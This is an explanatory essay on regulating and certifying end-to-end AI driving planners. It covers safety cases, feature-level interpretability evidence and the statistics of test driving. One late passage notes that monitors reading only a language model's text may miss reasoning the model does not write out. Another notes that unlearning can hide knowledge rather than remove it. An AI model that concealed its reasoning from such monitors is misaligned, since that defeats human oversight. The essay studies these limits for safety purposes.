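Both texts apply to systems that drive without constant supervision, including those that may ask a person to take over. Manufacturers must show with a safety case that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that the safety management system must pass an audit and that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the Japanese co-chair, presenting the drafts in March, said they depend more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on fixed tests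 with pass marks.

This approach gives manufacturers more opportunity to use evidence from inside the network than a list of driving tests would, since they can put any relevant evidence into a safety case. They can also leave the network's internals unexamined if their other evidence persuades the authority, so much will depend on what individual assessors ask for.

### The United States and China

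In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a driving network before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, questioned whether driverless cars should still need manual controls (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*). A change to that rule would affect the cabin but add no requirement for the software.

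NHTSA also publishes voluntary guidance on automated driving, which it began to update on 31 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that indexes regulatory documents, lists 15 possible chapters, including one on the safety case and one on verification with advanced testing methods. None is specifically about analysis of a trained model, although either of those two could cover it. Comments are due by July 2027.

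China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. A mandatory Chinese standard for data recorders in automated vehicles took effect at the start of 2026. These recorders help investigators establish what the system detected and did before a crash. To explain why a planner chose its path, investigators would also need the network and enough sensor data to rerun the decision.

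### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Rules for driverless vehicles do not apply to a system whose driver must keep watching the road. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance of this type, such as Tesla's supervised driving system, which the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved in 2026. For functions that existing rules do not allow, EU law lets one country grant provisional approval if the manufacturer submits test results showing an equivalent level of safety. The Commission and a committee of member states then decide whether to extend the approval to the whole EU.

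The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, objected to this procedure. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), published on 30 April, warned that a committee meeting "behind closed doors" could soon allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe based on a single national decision. On 30 June, ETSC wrote to EU transport ministers about the system, linking a crash in the United States to a gap in European oversight. Before the approval, ETSC's director had argued in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (Avenoso, 2026) that Regulation 171 had removed many limits on assisted driving without a matching change in how Europe monitors safety.

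Little of the evidence behind the Dutch decision seems to be public. Manufacturers give their approval documents to the authority, which does not normally publish them. Outsiders therefore can't check which scenarios RDW considered, or whether it examined anything about the network beyond its driving. Publishing the scenarios and results would answer much of ETSC's complaint without any interpretability research. It would also help researchers see where behavioural evidence is weak and evidence from inside the network might help.

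### Explainability as an objective in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency goes further than the vehicle regulators. Its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) makes explainability an objective in its own right. Applicants must identify who needs explanations, such as developers, certification staff or accident investigators, and what each needs to know, then document the methods that meet those needs. Separate objectives cover explanations for pilots and other users, because an explanation during a flight has to be short and arrive in time.

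The paper is guidance and does not prescribe a method, so an undemanding assessor might accept a heat map. It also covers only systems that assist people or work under their supervision, which would exclude a driverless car. Its approach would still be useful for cars because a manufacturer would have to state in advance what an investigator needs, and a block diagram would be unlikely to meet those needs.

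### Possible rules for end-to-end models

Japan has proposed that the UN consider specific requirements for end-to-end driving. Its paper of 2 October 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists three concerns about end-to-end models: outsiders have limited insight into how they reach decisions, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan suggests identifying the issues, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the rules.

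The Netherlands prefers to regulate the manufacturer's organisation, and its proposal of 22 October would require an audited management system for AI that covers data, model development, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that regulators would not need AI tests for individual products or a new approval for each model update, which would suit companies that retrain often. The proposal would also make regulators less likely to require evidence about a network's internals, because a manufacturer can pass an audit of its process without anyone examining the network.

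Another obstacle is that feature-level testing needs the weights and activations, which a supplier such as Wayve may not want to hand to every carmaker that buys its system. In a paper of 5 October, the United Kingdom considered letting suppliers obtain approval for a driving system separately from the car, and listed the possible withholding of information as one difficulty.

In 2024 the UN's vehicle forum retitled a draft resolution on AI in road vehicles as a guidance document because the text was not mature enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Intermediate drafts of amendments to the automated driving rules are now expected by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to another document on GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, a manufacturer that wants credit for understanding its network will have to argue for it in the safety case that the UN rules already require.

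## Building a safety argument from feature-level evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that engineers have to break the main claim into smaller ones and show what each document contributes to the argument. They often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

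*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tree for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator and accepts instructions from its user. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Below it are claims about what the model can do, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, divided further by situation, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing. A tester can check most of these by running the simulator. But the tree also contains the claim that SimLingo processes the camera information properly, and the car can behave correctly in a test even if it doesn't.

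The "car ahead" feature that influences the traffic-light score in GTRS suggests a claim of the same kind: the car stops at a red light because of the light, not the stopped car ahead. This wording can't be tested in a scene with both a red light and a stopped car. A good planner would stop for either, so neither turning the light green nor removing the car would change its plan on its own. The claim becomes testable if it is restated to mean that the light is sufficient, so that the planner would stop even if nothing in its activations represented a car ahead.

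A safety argument that a planner will stop at red lights depends on six claims: the planner has a red-light feature, the feature is labeled correctly, the feature drives the decision to stop, nothing else overrides it, all of this holds in unseen scenes, and it will still hold after the next software update. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that all six were true would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

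### A red-light feature with the right label

A probe or a sparse autoencoder could supply evidence that a red-light feature exists. Engineers would want the feature to reappear when they retrain the autoencoder's dictionary from another random start, and to be missing from an untrained copy of the planner. They also have to choose the dictionary's size. Motzkus and Bernhard measured how closely the best single feature followed the car's speed, acceleration and route command, all of which are inputs to GTRS. The correlation averaged 0.85 in their dictionary of 256 features, but 0.76 to 0.80 in the two dictionaries of 1,024, where the information was spread over more features. A red-light feature could split in the same way, for example into near and distant lights, and the safety argument would then have to cover every part.

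The evidence for traffic lights is poor so far. The best block in Tao and colleagues' spatialBSF dictionaries barely marked where the lights were, and probes distinguished red from green with only 66% accuracy.

To check the label, a tester has to change the light and the car ahead separately. Suppose a feature has these average values in four versions of the same scenes (the numbers are invented):

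| | Car ahead | Empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 5 | 1 |
| Green light | 4 | 0 |

This feature responds mostly to a car ahead, since removing the car changes its value by 4, while changing the light changes it by 1. A tester who looked only at the scenes that activate it most strongly might label it "red light", because they all contain one. Gagvani and colleagues' 193 pairs of images, one with a green light and one with a red, provide part of the data for such a table. It would also need the same images with the lead car erased. Manalu and colleagues erased objects in this way when testing those named in driving models' stated reasons.

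In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description has preserved much of the information. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could allow accurate rebuilding and still mislead a human reader. The researchers backed up their case studies with other methods. For a driving planner, edited images could provide an independent check on the descriptions.

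### From the feature to the stop

If a tester sets the red-light feature to its green-light value in a scene with a red light and an empty road, and the planner drives on, then that feature controls the decision. If the planner still stops after the tester sets every "car ahead" feature to its empty-road value, then the red light is sufficient to make it stop. Existing evidence does not establish either claim. In SMTS, the features that responded to an edited image changed braking in the predicted direction only 61% of the time. In GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard measured changes in the traffic-light score but did not count how often the chosen path changed.

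Other scores can still outweigh the feature. Suppose a planner combines its scores roughly as version 2 of the NAVSIM score does, with all terms except traffic lights and progress at their maximum:

total = traffic-light score × (5 × progress + 11) / 16

| Path (invented scores) | Traffic-light score | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the line | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Drive through | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

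The red-light feature has lowered the traffic-light score for driving through from nearly 1 to 0.75, but the planner still drives through. The safety argument therefore has to show that, in this scene, every path that crosses the line and makes full progress has a traffic-light score below 0.71 when the feature is active. A network verifier could try to prove this for the scoring heads, but the proof would also have to allow for the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out. That part is small in GTRS, but dictionaries that left out only 1% or 2% of the variance still changed its driving score noticeably.

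### Red lights nobody has tested

Testers usually argue that a system will cope with new scenes by driving it for a long time. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of driving n hours without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) derives the same rule for fatal accidents per kilometre. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a company needs about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 10,000 cars driving ten hours a day more than eight years. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 474 million hours.

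*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a stricter target. It puts the human rate at 10⁻⁶ fatalities per hour of driving and assumes that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for this on the road would take on the order of a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and three times as much for 95% confidence. The paper calls attempts to guarantee safety by accumulating miles "naive at best" and proposes a mathematical model of safe driving instead.

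The same rule applies to evidence about features. If a red-light feature responded correctly in all 193 of Gagvani and colleagues' image pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/193, or 1.6%.

### What a known mechanism could save

Testers want evidence about mechanisms partly because it could show where failures are possible, and so where to concentrate tests. In a hypothetical example, a car meets ten red lights an hour, and the limit is 10⁻⁸ red-light violations per hour, or one in a billion red lights. Black-box testing would therefore require 3 billion red lights without a violation.

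Suppose testers have shown that the car always stops when the red-light feature is strong, and that the feature is strong at 99.9% of red lights. Violations can then happen only at the other 0.1%, where the light may be distant, dirty or in front of a low sun. Because these lights are rare, the car can run up to one in a million of them and still meet the limit. Testers can show this with 3 million such lights and no violations, a thousandth of the original number of lights.

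In ordinary driving, it would still take 300 million hours to encounter 3 million weak lights. Testers save time only if they can use the feature's value to find such lights in existing recordings, or can create them in a simulator or on a test track. They would also have to show that these lights resemble the ones cars encounter on the road.

The saving depends on the tester's reading of the feature being almost perfect. Suppose that at one red light in a million, the reading is strong but the planner does not respond to the light and the car drives through. This would cause 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵ violations per hour, a thousand times the limit. To rule it out, testers would have to show that such errors affect fewer than one light in a billion, which again takes 3 billion red lights and eliminates the saving.

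Testers would need fewer lights if the car usually stopped for another reason when a light was misread. If it ran only one in a hundred of the misread lights, a misreading rate of one in ten million would just meet the limit, and testers would need 30 million lights to show it. But they would also need separate evidence for the one-in-a-hundred figure, because glare that disrupts the reading may well disable whatever else could have stopped the car. A formal proof about the planner's actual activations would avoid misreadings altogether, but it would hold only for the range of activations it covers.

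Testers also need correct labels for millions of lights. If another network supplies the labels, it may miss the same lights as the planner, and those errors would never appear in the results.

### After the next update

Strictly speaking, every change to the network restarts the count of failure-free hours. A company that updated its software every month would need a million cars driving ten hours a day to complete 300 million hours before the next update. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) therefore describes a process for creating a safety argument and maintaining it while the system is in use.

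Feature-level tests have a practical advantage here because engineers can save the edited images, interventions and pass criteria, then rerun the tests on a new version without a road test. They would first have to find the red-light feature again, because new weights can change its direction or split it into several features, and a dictionary trained on the old activations may fit the new ones poorly.

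Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in retrained language models with the same neuron in the original. They found that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, reuses functions the neurons already had. If planners behave the same way, engineers could carry over most labels after a small update and check only the neurons that changed. They could not do this for a planner trained from scratch, because its neurons would not correspond to those in the old one.

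Shone and Dunlap also studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, retraining GTRS to stop using the lead car as a cue for the traffic light might leave the old connection in place, and it could reappear in unusual scenes. The planner could pass every new test on an empty road, and only examining its internals would show that the connection remained.

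### Counting features instead of neurons

Features could also replace neurons in a measure of test coverage. The simplest measure would be the fraction of features in the dictionary that a test set activates. This would probably reach 100% as quickly as neuron coverage does. In the dictionary Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS, 64 of the 256 features are active for any one path. If all features were equally common and independent, twenty paths would leave less than one feature uncovered on average, and GTRS scores thousands of paths in every scene. Real features are not equally common or independent, so some would take longer to cover, but full coverage would still be weak evidence that the testing was thorough.

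A stricter measure, borrowed from MC/DC, could require two scenes for each named feature that differ only in that feature and lead the controller to choose different paths. For the red-light feature, the scenes could show the same empty junction with a red light and with a green one. If the path stays the same, the tester has found either a fault or a feature that does not matter there. Feature-guided analysis could help because the rules it extracts from a network define when a named feature counts as present.

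Combinations of features matter too, as the example of a red light without a car ahead shows. A dictionary of 256 features has 32,640 pairs, and each pair has four on/off combinations, which makes about 130,000 cases. Many are impossible, such as a left-turn and a right-turn instruction at the same time. A tester can recognise and exclude these because the features have names.

The percentage would still depend on the dictionary. The same test set could cover every feature in a dictionary of 256 but a much smaller share of one with 1,024. Counting neurons would avoid this because a network has a fixed number of them, and Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well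 than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If neurons in driving networks were similarly interpretable, testers could count named neurons and would not have to account for activations that a dictionary fails to explain.

A high percentage alone would not show that the tests are complete. The features would also have to account for everything that affects the plan, including rare events, which autoencoders tend to miss. Each label would have to be right over the feature's whole range, and the tests would have to include every combination that matters. Motzkus and Bernhard describe fully understanding the concepts and how they interact as "a largely open research problem".

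Even then, coverage could not reveal a feature that the planner never learned. If the planner never learned to recognise a child half hidden behind a parked car, it has no feature for this, and the tests can reach 100% coverage without including such a child. Code coverage has the same limit, since it can't reveal missing code. Testers can find such gaps only by starting from a list of requirements and looking for the feature that serves each one. A contribution to the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) calls this kind of traceability in ordinary software the backbone of the evidence in a safety case. A requirement with no matching feature would be a more useful finding than any coverage score, although the planner might still meet the requirement in a way that the dictionary doesn't show.

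### Whether behaviour is enough

Some would argue that behavioral testing makes feature-level evidence unnecessary. People get hurt by what a car does, and a car that stops at every red light is safe at red lights regardless of what in its network causes it to stop. We also license human drivers without examining their brains. If the lead-car correlation in GTRS matters, it must change the path in some scene, and a tester can put that scene in the test set. Once the car has passed that test, the feature adds nothing to the safety argument.

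Showing that a controller matches human drivers takes less test driving than showing it is a thousand times safer. Using the round figure of 10⁻⁶ fatalities per hour for human drivers, it takes 3 million hours without a fatal crash. Waymo's 200 million miles amount to about 6.7 million hours at 30 miles per hour, which would be enough even with two fatal crashes. Feature-level evidence also introduces its own errors, and Advani and colleagues found that a monitor did just as well without the activations. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) describes a proposal to certify AI through specification, realisation and tests instead of explanations.

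The argument is convincing for common situations. If a planner ran one red light in ten whenever the road ahead was empty, test drivers would notice on the first day. The argument is weaker for rare combinations of conditions. Suppose the planner fails only when the road is empty and a lorry hides the upper half of the light, which happens once in 50 million hours. A test of 10 million hours would have an 82% chance of missing the failure, although its rate is twice the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. A tester who knew that the planner relied on the lead car could spend an afternoon setting up scenes with an empty road and a partly hidden light.

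Statistics from test driving also assume that future driving will resemble the tests. A planner that learned to stop for red lights and one that learned to stop for queues of cars may have identical test records, but when the company moves to a city with less traffic, only the first planner's record is still good evidence of how it will drive. Behaviour can hide a fault even in a scene that testers have tried many times. In Motional's road tests, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but the emergency brake was responsible, and CW-Net's explanation alerted the team to this.

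A determined black-box tester might have noticed the emergency brake in the car's logs, and could vary traffic density without knowing about any features. Looking inside the network therefore helps mostly by showing testers which conditions to test. This is valuable because there are far too many combinations to try them all, but the company still needs driving tests or a proof to establish a failure rate.

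The seminar report makes a stronger demand, "Explainability first!", at least from the point of view of external safety assessors. An assessor who sees only a record of successful tests has to trust that the tests included the right scenes. With a correct explanation of the mechanism, the assessor could judge whether the tests covered the cases where it might fail. But a plausible explanation that is wrong could persuade an assessor to accept fewer tests, which would be worse than having no explanation.

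### Explainability in current research programmes

Researchers have proposed many uses for explanations in certification but have tested few of them. *The Contribution of XAI* mentions that developers could use an interpretability analysis as a pass/fail criterion when they validate a model. It also notes that most studies are theoretical or limited to particular uses, and that there is less systematic evidence on what explanations contribute to certification as a whole. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, an annex of ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property. They consider checking whether an explanation is correct to be the open challenge.

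Germany is funding a project on such arguments called Safe AI Engineering, which runs from March 2025 to February 2028 with a budget of €34.5 million. Its 24 partners include Mercedes-Benz, Porsche, Bosch, the testing company TÜV AI.Lab and the federal road research institute. The project also funded Motzkus and Bernhard's study. According to *Safe AI Engineering*, a description by Fraunhofer IKS, one of the research institutes involved, the partners will develop a safety argument for an AI function over its whole life, from planning to monitoring on the road. The description lists explainability among the methods but does not specify how much weight an explanation would carry as evidence.

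The project will study its example, a pedestrian detector, in three use cases of increasing complexity. Like the traffic-sign network in Hawkins's example, a detector is easier to check than an end-to-end planner. Fraunhofer IKS is working on a method for writing safety requirements as contracts for each component and measuring how far the component fulfils them. A contract for a feature inside a planner might require the feature to exceed a threshold at every red light within 80 metres. Feature-level evidence would then have a definite place in the safety case, provided that the feature was labelled correctly and the planner used it.

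Companies that build language models have more experience with these methods, and they have lowered their ambitions. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand networks fully towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain and is no longer either team's main goal, but a claim that feature coverage is complete would need something close to one. Such a claim may be more achievable for a planner like SMTS, which passes everything it takes from the image through 384 numbers, than for a language model.

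Lindsey does not conclude that testing from the outside is enough. Newer language models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. The team also investigates incidents in which a model did something unwanted, and explaining them often requires knowing which factors in the situation drove the decision. Accident investigators would need to know the same about a car that ran a red light.

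Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A car company that used a red-light feature in its safety case would have even less room for error, because an unnoticed misreading at one light in a million could already exceed the limit by a factor of a thousand. For now, such a feature could help the company choose tests and investigate failures, but could not justify fewer hours of test driving.
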